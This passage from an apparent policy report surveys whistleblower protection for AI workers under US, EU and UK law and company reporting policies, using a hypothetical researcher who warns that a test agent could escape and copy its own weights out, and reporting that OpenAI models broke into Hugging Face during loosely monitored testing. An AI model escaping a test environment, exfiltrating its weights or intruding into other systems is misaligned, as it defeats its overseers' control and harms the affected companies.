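The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, where courts have interpreted it for more than three decades. Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not required a looming catastrophe, but Bullock and Arnold expect that the phrase would exclude fears of highly speculative future harm. Ines's warning is specific enough, since she can name the server, the date of the test and what the agent can do. Whether the danger is substantial depends, as in New York, on what the agent could damage if it got out.

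The bill's most contested wording is about a failure to respond. Gitau and colleagues say that no other federal whistleblower law contains it. They fear that a worker would have to prove the danger and also show that the company's response was inadequate, while the company could defend itself by pointing to any response at all. For example, Ines's company might limit the download server to an approved list the night before the test, then argue that it had dealt with the problem.

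This objection is a little overstated. The bill also protects information about conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" fits the definition, so Ines would only have to prove that she had good reason to think the fix was inadequate. But lawyers would still spend years arguing about what an appropriate response is. Congress could avoid that by deleting the words, without losing anything useful.

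She may also be protected for reporting a security lapse. The hole in the test environment would arguably be one if the agent could copy its own weights to an outside server, where anybody might find them. This protection doesn't depend on how the company responded.

Under the bill, a worker who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, she could go to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal fees. No contract could waive these rights, and the company could not force her into private arbitration first. The bill offers no financial awards for whistleblowing. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Congress typically creates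 such awards only when it sets standards for a whole industry.

The bill allows up to six years to file a lawsuit, but a worker must first complain to the Labor Department. That complaint would follow procedures from an aviation safety law, which normally allow 90 days to file. A worker who spent four months looking for a lawyer could therefore miss the deadline.

The remedy could also shrink if courts don't count lost equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. An engineer earning that much who was out of work for two years would lose about $1.1 million. If a court counted only her cash salary as back pay, doubling it would also give her about $1.1 million. The doubling would then only replace the missing equity, without covering any rise in the share price. Courts disagree about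 whether unvested equity counts, and Sayidali and colleagues want to add a sentence to the bill that explicitly makes taking back equity a form of retaliation.

### Congress and the rival bills

S. 1792 went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee in May 2025 and had not moved by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill stalled despite support. Senator Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that twenty-two groups had written to the committee's chairman in favour of it. More than thirty senators from both parties belong to a whistleblower protection caucus, according to OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*.

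Its sponsors have tried to bypass the committee in two ways. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection can stop. S. 1792 was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

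At the start of December, members of Congress were still arguing over additions to the defence bill, mostly about AI chip exports (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The whistleblower protections were not yet law. If Congress doesn't pass them before the session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again with a new bill. Democrats will then control both chambers, which will put Coons in the majority, along with Ted Lieu, who introduced the House version with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Grassley will be in the minority.

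Obernolte is also behind the main rival, the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft he released in June with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It had its own whistleblower protections, and Sayidali and colleagues praise it with more reservations than they do S. 1792. The draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. Obernolte and Trahan later split it up, and the safety rules for the largest models became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. According to Trahan's office, cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), federal rules under that bill would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

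The override, which lawyers call preemption, would affect some whistleblower protections more than others. Section 740 and section 1102.5 apply to every industry, so they would probably survive. A Californian could still report a breach of the new federal duties, because section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law. But she could lose SB 53's protection for reporting dangers that break no law, and her right to an anonymous reporting channel, unless Congress replaced them. In November Trahan was reworking the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

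The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An official who received a warning like Ines's would then have the power to act on it if the danger were large enough, which no whistleblower statute provides.

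Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. It too would override some state laws. After safety advocates objected, the company said it would rewrite the wording, which it called "not precise enough", The Next Web reported.

### Too narrow, or a licence to leak

Campaigners support S. 1792 but think it should go further. They worry most about people who never come forward. The bill would make it impossible to sign away the right to report, but it would not punish a company for writing a contract that appears to do so. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The report found that sweeping secrecy agreements deter reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. Campaigners want an equivalent of SEC Rule 21F-17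 for AI workers. The request is modest because AI companies already have to take the SEC's rule into account when they write contracts.

Gitau and colleagues also want fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue and protection for outside evaluators who have access to a company's models. They would cover reports of breaches of state AI laws, which S. 1792 leaves out although the states have passed most of the rules on AI. Foreign staff on work visas may lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs, so the proposal would treat withdrawing visa sponsorship as retaliation and let these workers keep working in the United States while their complaints are pending.

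Another of their proposals is to presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as California's SB 497 already does. Ines lost her job six weeks after her report, so her company would have to explain the dismissal from the start. However, an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a report to protect herself. Her employer could still win by producing the record of her poor work, but it might keep her on to avoid the dispute. Since it is already easy to show that a report was a contributing factor in a punishment, the presumption would add less than the other changes.

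Companies fear the opposite, that a broad law would protect leaks. Bullock and Arnold reply that S. 1792 protects disclosures only to officials and people inside the company. A worker who sent documents to a newspaper or a rival would have no protection. The bill also covers only a "lawful act", so it wouldn't excuse breaking into files. It requires only that companies not retaliate, which may be why some commentators who usually oppose AI regulation have welcomed California's version.

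These replies answer most of the objection. But S. 1792 sets no limit on how much a report may contain. It also lets workers send reports to any member of Congress, whose office may not be equipped to protect a model's design from foreign spies. Congress could protect only reports made in confidence, as it did with trade secret immunity, and only the technical detail that a report needs. That would reassure companies and burden whistleblowers very little.

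The two sides disagree most about public disclosure, as they did over the "Right to Warn" letter. Gitau and colleagues would protect a worker who goes public if official channels have failed, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that reporting would be futile. They would not protect disclosure of classified information. They concede that such a federal law would be unprecedented in the United States. An employer could reply that a public warning might draw attackers to a weakness before it is fixed.

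Ines's case is a good argument for at least a narrow exception. If she writes to the attorney general on Thursday, nobody is likely to stop a test that starts on Monday. The companies whose systems the agent might enter could use her warning, and she could tell them to watch for an intrusion without revealing anything about the model's design. Neither the laws in the table nor S. 1792 lists these companies as recipients.

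## Whistleblower law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the United States, Ines's protection depends on which state she works in and what kind of wrongdoing she reports. The European Union sets minimum rules for all its member states in *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. Member states had until 17 December 2021 to write it into national law. Their laws may give more protection than the Directive requires, but not less.

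### Whom the Directive protects

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, almost regardless of their contract. They include employees, freelancers, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and the staff of contractors and suppliers, as well as former workers and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. The Directive also protects anyone who helps with the report, and colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation at work because of it. A freelancer who grades a model's answers therefore has the same protection as an employed researcher.

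The Directive is narrower on subject matter, covering breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, public health, consumer protection, privacy and the security of computer networks. Conduct that defeats the purpose of those rules counts as a breach even if it is technically lawful. The Directive also covers breaches that have not happened yet, if there is a reasonable suspicion that they are very likely. Ines must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it falls within these fields. Member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

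### Where to report, and when to go public

In the EU, a company with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. It has seven days to acknowledge a report and then up to three months to tell the reporter what action it is taking. It must keep the reporter's identity, and any detail that could reveal it, from everyone except the staff who handle reports. A security team that searched prompt logs to find out who wrote a report would undermine that duty and would struggle to justify the search under the GDPR.

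Ines can also go straight to a public authority without telling her manager first. The authority has the same deadlines, though it can take six months to give feedback in justified cases. Each country decides whether its authorities must follow up anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously and is later identified keeps her protection either way.

The Directive protects a person who goes to the press or posts online only in limited circumstances. She is protected if she has already reported to an authority, directly or after first reporting to the company, and nobody took appropriate action in time. She is also protected if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

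Ines, who learned on Thursday that a risky test would start on Monday, could rely on the second circumstance if the test breached EU law. American campaigners have asked Congress for a similar exception. The Directive defines public disclosure as putting information in the public domain, so a private warning to the companies whose systems the agent might enter doesn't clearly qualify. A public post would have firmer protection, but it could also alert attackers.

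### Dismissal, documents and contracts

If Ines is dismissed and sues, she has to show only that she made a report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the company proves that it had "duly justified grounds". The company could still cite the files she opened outside her project, but it would need to explain why that justified dismissal.

Retaliation under the Directive includes giving a bad reference, refusing to renew a temporary contract, blacklisting someone in their industry and ending a supplier's contract early. Blacklisting and early termination matter most to freelancers, because a company can usually stop using them without a dismissal.

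The Directive also overrides confidentiality agreements. A person who reports properly isn't liable for breaking one, or for disclosing trade secrets, if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach she reported. She also isn't liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. That exception could leave someone who opened files without permission liable, since unauthorised access to a computer system is a crime in many countries. No contract can waive these rights, including through an arbitration clause.

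The Directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, so it offers little to someone who reports on a secret military AI project.

### Article 87 and the missing year

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act and to the protection of the people who make them (text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*). It has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, because it is not among the exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

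The Act's duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, had begun a year earlier. In the meantime, staff who reported a breach of those duties had no assured protection. The European Commission acknowledged this when it opened a reporting tool in November 2025. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the Commission said that confidentiality would be the main safeguard until August 2026, although some reports about product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security already qualified for legal protection.

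*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the campaign group AIWI, argued that the gap was smaller because the whole AI Act is a product safety law and the Directive already covered product safety. This is reasonable, but the Directive covers product safety through a list of specific laws in an annex, and Article 87 would have been largely unnecessary if the Act had already qualified. Somebody who reported in the spring of 2026 and lost her job that autumn may need a court to decide whether the Directive already covered the Act, since Article 87 has no rule for reports made before it applied.

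### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Its whistleblower tool accepts reports from people with a professional connection to those providers, or to the providers of other AI systems that the Office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Office can ask questions through a secure inbox, and the reporter can answer them anonymously.

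Three staff members receive all the reports, according to AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies. They need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. According to Pingen, the Office has seven working days to confirm receipt, fourteen to say whether it can handle the case, and three to six months to give feedback.

The tool hides a reporter's name from the Office, but her employer may still identify her by other means, such as a draft of her report in her prompt log. If the Office later asks the company about a document that only four people could open, the company will have a short list of suspects.

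PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* compares the tool with the Office's two other channels.

| Channel | Who can use it | Subject | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to the provider | Breaches of the Act and other harmful practices | Yes |
| Complaints tool | Anyone | AI systems that the Office supervises, but not the duties of general-purpose model providers | No |
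| Downstream channel | Companies that build products on another company's model | The model provider's duties | No |

A member of the public who suspects that a company skipped the safety assessment of its newest model therefore has no formal complaint channel at the Office. This makes insiders more important to enforcement. The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures for the reports received or their results.

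### A danger that breaks no EU rule

The Directive protects Ines only if she reasonably believes that the danger involves a breach of EU law. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to PPC Land's summary. Letting an agent with hacking skills reach the internet could breach both duties.

The company could reply that the model is unreleased. The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, Ines could argue that a breach is very likely, or that testing it this way defeats the purpose of the rules. Her argument would be much weaker if the company planned to keep the model for its own research. By contrast, the "substantial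 and specific danger" standard in New York's law and the bill before Congress depends on how serious and concrete the danger is, whether or not any rule forbids it.

Some member states have filled this gap in their own laws. The Irish appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists "actions endangering health, safety, or the environment" among the wrongdoing that Irish law covers. French law protects people who report, in good faith and without direct payment, a threat or harm to the public interest, even if it breaks no law. Ines would therefore have a better claim in Ireland or France than under the Directive alone.

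### The British test

The United Kingdom left the EU's legal system a year before the Directive's deadline and never adopted it. Its Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblowing rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and shows a listed type of wrongdoing, as HCR Law's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) explains. The original list covers crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, danger to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage and attempts to conceal any of these. The Employment Rights Act 2025 expressly added sexual harassment from April 2026.

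Danger to health or safety is a separate item on the list, so it doesn't have to involve a breach of the law. But the danger must be likely, and an appeal tribunal held in 2003 that "likely" means more probable than not. A researcher who thinks there is a 2% chance that a model will help someone make a biological weapon might fail that test. Her lawyer could argue that exposing the public to such a risk already endangers them. As in New York, Ines would also need to show a danger to people, not just to a company.

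The public interest test is usually easier to meet. Tribunals consider how many people the wrongdoing affects and how serious it is, according to Legal 500's *What The Government’s Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026). A complaint about Ines's own bonus would probably fail, while a warning about a model with millions of users would probably pass.

British law protects employees, agency workers and trainees from their first day, but it does not cover many self-employed people. If an employer dismisses an employee mainly because of her disclosure, the dismissal is automatically unfair, and the usual cap on compensation does not apply. Unlike the EU Directive, British law does not presume retaliation. The employee has only seven days after her dismissal to ask a tribunal for interim relief, which, if granted, usually continues her pay until the case ends.

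### Whom a British AI worker can tell

Ines could tell her employer or her own lawyer. She could also go directly to a "prescribed person", a regulator or other body that the law names for particular subjects. There are more than 90 of these, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026). To go to one, she must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true. This standard is hard to meet for someone who has seen a blank column but not the follow-up.

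The UK has no general AI regulator, so an AI worker has to find an existing body that covers her concern. The Health and Safety Executive handles risks to the public from people's work, which is probably the closest fit for a dangerous experiment, though its expertise is in factories and building sites. The Information Commissioner's Office handles misuse of personal data, including excessive monitoring of staff. Members of Parliament are also prescribed persons for any subject on the list.

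A worker who goes to a journalist has to meet stricter conditions. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in the circumstances. Unless the wrongdoing is exceptionally serious, she must also have already raised it, or reasonably fear retaliation or loss of evidence. A contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure is void.

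### The 2026 consultation

On 12 October 2026 the UK government opened what it calls the most comprehensive review of whistleblowing law since 1998. Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) reports that the consultation covers whether the law's list of wrongdoing captures the risks of AI to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. The item on health and safety already covers many physical dangers. A new category would be most useful for threats such as weak protection of model weights, where no particular person is likely to be hurt and the company may not be breaking any law.

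The government is also considering whether to drop the "substantially true" requirement for reports to regulators, which would help AI workers at least as much as a new category would. Other proposals would protect some self-employed people, require employers with 50 or more staff to have reporting procedures, and double the time limit for seeking interim relief to 14 days. The government's preferred way to help workers find the right prescribed person is an AI-assisted tool. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027, and Littler Mendelson expects the government's response later that year (*UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform*, 2026).

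### Working in Europe for an American company

If Ines worked in the company's Paris office, she could rely on French law even if her contract specified California law. She could report to a French authority or to the AI Office. If the company dismissed her, it would have to justify the decision, even if managers in San Francisco had made it and all the records were there.

British law can protect an AI worker in London who reports wrongdoing abroad, including breaches of another country's law. If she believed that her company was breaking California's SB 53, she could tell her manager and be protected. California's attorney general and the AI Office are not prescribed persons, so to be protected when reporting to either, she would have to meet the stricter conditions that apply to disclosures to journalists. People outside the EU can use the AI Office's tool, but AIWI warns that the Directive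 doesn't protect them against retaliation. Her main safeguard would therefore be anonymity, as it would be for a worker in California.

When the evidence is on an American server, the safest approach is usually to describe it and let the regulator collect it. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that, under the AI Act, the AI Office can require a provider of general-purpose models to hand over documents, and can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient. The Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, some of them about safety, security and outside testing. Ines could give the Office the title and date of the test report and the name of the team that holds it, which would also make it harder for the company to answer with a vague summary.

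Copying the file is riskier. A French court should apply the Directive's protection, but the company might sue in the United States over documents taken from a server there. The American trade secret immunity covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, so it probably wouldn't extend to an official in Brussels. Ines's shares may also be at risk, since American parent companies often grant shares under American law. A threat to cancel them because of her report would be retaliation under the Directive, but she might have to contest the cancellation in an American court.

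## Company channels for reporting concerns

An AI worker is likely to report a danger to their own company before writing to an EU or California regulator. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give some staff an anonymous way to report internally, but the companies design it themselves. By mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had published a whistleblowing policy.

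### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI (2026) revised its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January. Employees, interns, agency staff and anyone else who provides services to the company may use it. Former employees are not on that list, although an appendix adds them in the European Union. Under the policy, contract workers should raise concerns with their own employer first unless the matter involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency.

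Suppose Ines works at OpenAI and wants to report that someone skipped a test, leaving a blank column in the results table. OpenAI's reporting policy has separate tracks for misconduct and for AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally breaking OpenAI's safety rules. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that a model could harm customers or society, such as a gap in the process before a launch. Ines doesn't know whether the test was skipped on purpose, so her report could fit either track.

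If OpenAI treats the concern as misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews people. Ines should get an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances.

The safety track has none of these deadlines, and OpenAI states that its reviews are not formal investigations. The Compliance team consults experts and considers whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter, or pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or a committee of the board. The reviewers don't have to decide whether the decision was correct. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this, since safety researchers often disagree in good faith and a compliance officer is badly placed to overrule them. But Ines wouldn't know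 when to expect an answer. If she has evidence that someone skipped the test deliberately, she should say so, because that could make it a misconduct case.

She can also report anonymously through OpenAI's Integrity Line, which lets the company send her questions without learning who she is. She may go to an outside authority at any time without telling OpenAI. The policy names the SEC, the National Labor Relations Board, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline.

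Journalists are not on that list, and OpenAI gives media leaks as an example of misconduct. The company claimed broader protection in a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year. Asked whether it protects staff who go to outsiders such as regulators and accredited journalists after internal channels fail, OpenAI chose "full" protection, but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. Outside the EU, the company's published policy does not protect staff who go to the press.

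OpenAI also lists the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. Companies have a legitimate reason for such a rule, because they may have to preserve business messages for a court. But AI workers increasingly discuss safety in private. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026, staff at several companies compared notes in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). A chat about the news on a personal phone may not break OpenAI's rule, but one that includes a test result probably would. If Ines shared a result this way, a colleague could report her through the same anonymous line that she might use to report the missing test.

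### Two warnings about test monitoring

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. The New York Times saw the messages and reported the exchange in an article carried by DT Next. The Times's sources also said that staff had raised such concerns for months, and that each time the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly.

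An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also said it recognised that it needed to move faster, had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

The employees' account is one-sided, and they spoke anonymously. Executives at a company this size receive many warnings that come to nothing. But these employees first raised their safety concerns through ordinary discussion, as OpenAI's policy recommends, and people with the power to act answered them.

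The formal safety track might not have helped them either. Senior executives had read the warning and decided to go ahead, so a reviewer could have concluded that the right people had made an informed decision. An independent judgment on whether the monitoring was adequate, or a right to appeal to the board's safety committee, would have been more useful.

Internal warnings sometimes work. In late September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. By then the company was under intense public scrutiny, an advantage the two employees had not had.

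### Anthropic's narrower policy

In December 2025, Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy for suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its public framework for managing catastrophic risks. Separate policies, which Anthropic had not published, cover other misconduct, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic wrote the published policy for employees and board members, but outside research partners and evaluators can apparently also use it.

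Staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, an outside vendor. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for the framework, who was Jared Kaplan when the policy came out. Reports about the officer's behaviour go to the company's president instead. The officer has the expertise and authority to act on complaints. However, a report about a skipped test could call into question a decision he had approved without accusing him of anything, and it would then still go to him.

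The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic no points for deadlines, either for acknowledging a report or for giving feedback within three months. It gave full marks for protecting staff who report that the company has deceived outside evaluators or suppressed safety results.

Because the policy's scope is narrow, its usefulness also depends on how strict the framework is. The index criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitment to pause development in a later version of the framework. A researcher who thinks that change was dangerous has no breach to report. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that its whistleblowing rules also cover credible safety concerns that don't involve a breach of a specific policy, but outsiders can't check this against the published document.

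### What other companies have published

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and found less from the other large American developers:

| Company | What outsiders can read | Policy quality, out of 10 | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 | B |
| OpenAI | Full policy | 5.4 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 | C− |
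| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | A short statement | 1.0 | F |

Google's code lists who staff can report to, bans retaliation and applies to contract staff. Meta's code refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that isn't publicly available. Meta told the institute that it was also writing a procedure under which reports about AI risks would reach its chief AI officer. xAI has said only that its staff are protected if they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

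The institute mentions Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as companies that publish annual whistleblowing statistics. Microsoft is not among the nine companies that the index grades. None of the AI developers in the table publishes such statistics, though Anthropic has promised to monitor how well its policy works and has informally given METR some information about the policy's use.

Karl Koch, who leads AIWI, told Transformer that one AI company had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their policies. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

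### How far to trust the grades

For the policy scores, the institute rated each company on 29 items, such as whether it acknowledges reports within seven days. Most of the items came from an international standard and the EU's Whistleblower Directive. The institute counted both public documents and the companies' survey answers, which is why Google DeepMind outscores OpenAI without publishing a policy. A panel of seven experts then set the broader governance grades, which also reflect each company's legal structure and its past treatment of critics.

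The scores are less precise than their decimal places suggest. OpenAI received 0 out of 10 for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes such a system. Full marks on that item would raise its average from 5.4 to 5.6 and nearly eliminate Anthropic's lead. OpenAI also received full marks for its deadlines, even though they don't apply to safety concerns.

None of the nine companies earned a point for measuring whether its reporting channel works, or for checking for retaliation for a year after a case closes.

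AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) examines one policy more closely. The group had sent OpenAI a critique of its three-page 2024 version. The 13-page replacement wholly or partly addressed 8 of the group's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical, though OpenAI said it had already begun the revision. AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's, but listed several gaps:

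- **Enforceability:** the ban on retaliation may be only a voluntary promise wherever no statute backs it up.
- **Privilege:** OpenAI does not rule out withholding its discussions of a report as confidential legal advice, which could deprive a dismissed reporter of evidence.
- **Independence:** it is unclear how independent the Compliance team is from the legal department and executives.
- **Appeals:** a reporter who disagrees with the outcome has no stated route to the board's safety committee.
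- **Identity:** only the EU appendix requires the reporter's consent before the company shares identifying details.
- **SB 53:** the policy doesn't commit to some of the law's requirements, such as monthly updates.

AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do some of these things in practice. Staff who can't see that in writing still have to guess.

A good policy also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Meta's policy score is close to OpenAI's, but Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn said their firings were having a chilling effect on colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said the researchers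 had mishandled sensitive information. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing.

There is little evidence on how AI workers feel about raising safety concerns. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which 82% of AI workers stayed quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. Some of them may still write to a manager afterwards, so the figure doesn't show how many would use a formal channel. The Future of Life Institute suggests a more direct measure, an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

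### How monitoring identifies an anonymous reporter

OpenAI says it has no access to the metadata that would identify someone who uses its Integrity Line. This assurance does not cover workers' use of company laptops, AI assistants or shared drives.

Suppose Ines sends an anonymous report that the results table has a blank column. The company's file records show that 40 people opened the table that month, and its browser records show that three of them visited the reporting site from a work laptop. One of the three had asked the company's AI assistant whether someone can be fired for reporting a safety gap. The company can now identify a likely reporter without breaking into the reporting line.

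Ines can reduce the risk by using her own phone, away from the office network, but she can't hide that she opened the table. If she leaves out the details that point to her, such as the table's title, the investigator may not have enough information. OpenAI warns that it might not be able to investigate a vague report.

An investigator may unintentionally narrow the list of people who could have written the report. To find out why the column is blank, he has to learn who worked on the table, and the file records are the obvious place to look. If he interviews only the four people who could have noticed the gap, their colleagues will also guess that one of them wrote the report.

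The risk is greater if the same people handle reports and search for leakers. Under OpenAI's policy, security investigators can receive misconduct reports, and the security team may lead investigations. This makes sense for reports of theft, but the security team has reportedly also used a version of ChatGPT to look for employees who talk to journalists. An employee who knows this could reasonably worry that, if she reported a concern, the team would suspect her when a story later appeared in the press.

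### Who suffers retaliation

Citing research by Kohn and colleagues, AIWI warns insiders that people who report internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Its article on Anthropic's policy gives a similar figure, 95%, for cases documented by the SEC.

These numbers partly reflect where whistleblowers start. Most report internally first, so most victims of retaliation would be internal reporters even if both routes were equally risky. AIWI also reports that 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021 began with an internal report. If that share holds for whistleblowers in general, and 20 out of every 100 suffer retaliation, then 19 of the 75 who reported internally would suffer it, or about 25%, compared with one of the 25 who went straight outside, or 4%. The risk would be about six times as high for those who reported internally.

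If 90% of all whistleblowers start internally, however, the same calculation makes internal reporting only about twice as risky. The true share may be nearer 90%, because people who never go beyond their employer don't appear in the SEC's successful cases. Part of the remaining difference is probably due to employers often not knowing who wrote to a regulator. Internal reporting therefore looks riskier, but nobody has measured well by how much. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before raising anything serious is sensible on either estimate.

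### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied what happens to whistleblowers over the whole course of a case. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, including energy and intelligence. For each case they recorded up to 58 facts from interviews, news reports and academic work, and gave a range where information was missing.

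Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83% had reported outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and about as many had feared retaliation.

That doubt matters for companies that want to keep concerns in-house. Workers may abandon even a channel that promises perfect anonymity if nothing happens after they use it. The six named cases that AIWI studied at AI and technology companies followed a similar path from internal channels to outside ones, and each led to some change at the company.

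Both samples consist of well-known cases, so they provide little evidence about people whose manager listened and fixed the problem. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they included only successful reports and that nearly three-quarters of their cases were American. With 30 cases, chance alone could move the retaliation figure by about 18 percentage points either way. Only four people in their sample sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified. Beri and Baker think anonymous whistleblowers are underrepresented because they seldom become famous.

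### Proposed remedies

OpenAI and Anthropic already use outside reporting software, which makes it harder for the company to see who sent a message. But the message still goes to the company, so its contents can reveal who wrote it. An outside body that received the reports itself could protect the author better, for example by asking the company for the results of every safety test so that it could not tell which test the report was about.

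AIWI offers a more limited service called Third Opinion. Insiders can anonymously ask questions of independent experts, whom they help choose, without revealing confidential information. Ines could ask whether a company would normally run this kind of test before release. The answer might settle her worry before she accused anyone, or make her more confident about reporting it.

Companies could also deny report handlers access to prompt logs and security staff access to the reports. If an investigator needed file records, a third person could retrieve them for a whole project without knowing why. The company would ban any search meant to identify a reporter, record every search of an individual's log, and let a board committee or outside auditor check those records. The Future of Life Institute's criteria already include an audit trail and regular third-party certification.

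Such a wall would need an exception, or an employee copying model weights could file a safety report to block a search. Security staff could continue an investigation that began before the report or relied on separate evidence, and the auditor could check the dates. The company would catch leakers somewhat more slowly, but staff would have better reason to believe that the channel was safe.

Beri and Baker propose an office outside the companies to receive reports of breaches of AI regulation across the industry. People could report anonymously through a lawyer or a secure website, and the office could advise people unsure whether they had seen a breach. It would need enough staff to handle the reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and 47 people received awards. Critics say the team that sifts these tips has only 30 to 50 people.

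They also want the office to pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty, probably more than the SEC's 10% to 30%, because AI workers may give up highly paid careers. That works only if the penalties are large. SB 53 caps most fines at $1 million, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, a little more than half the median annual pay of an Anthropic engineer.

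## Dismissals of AI researchers over sensitive information

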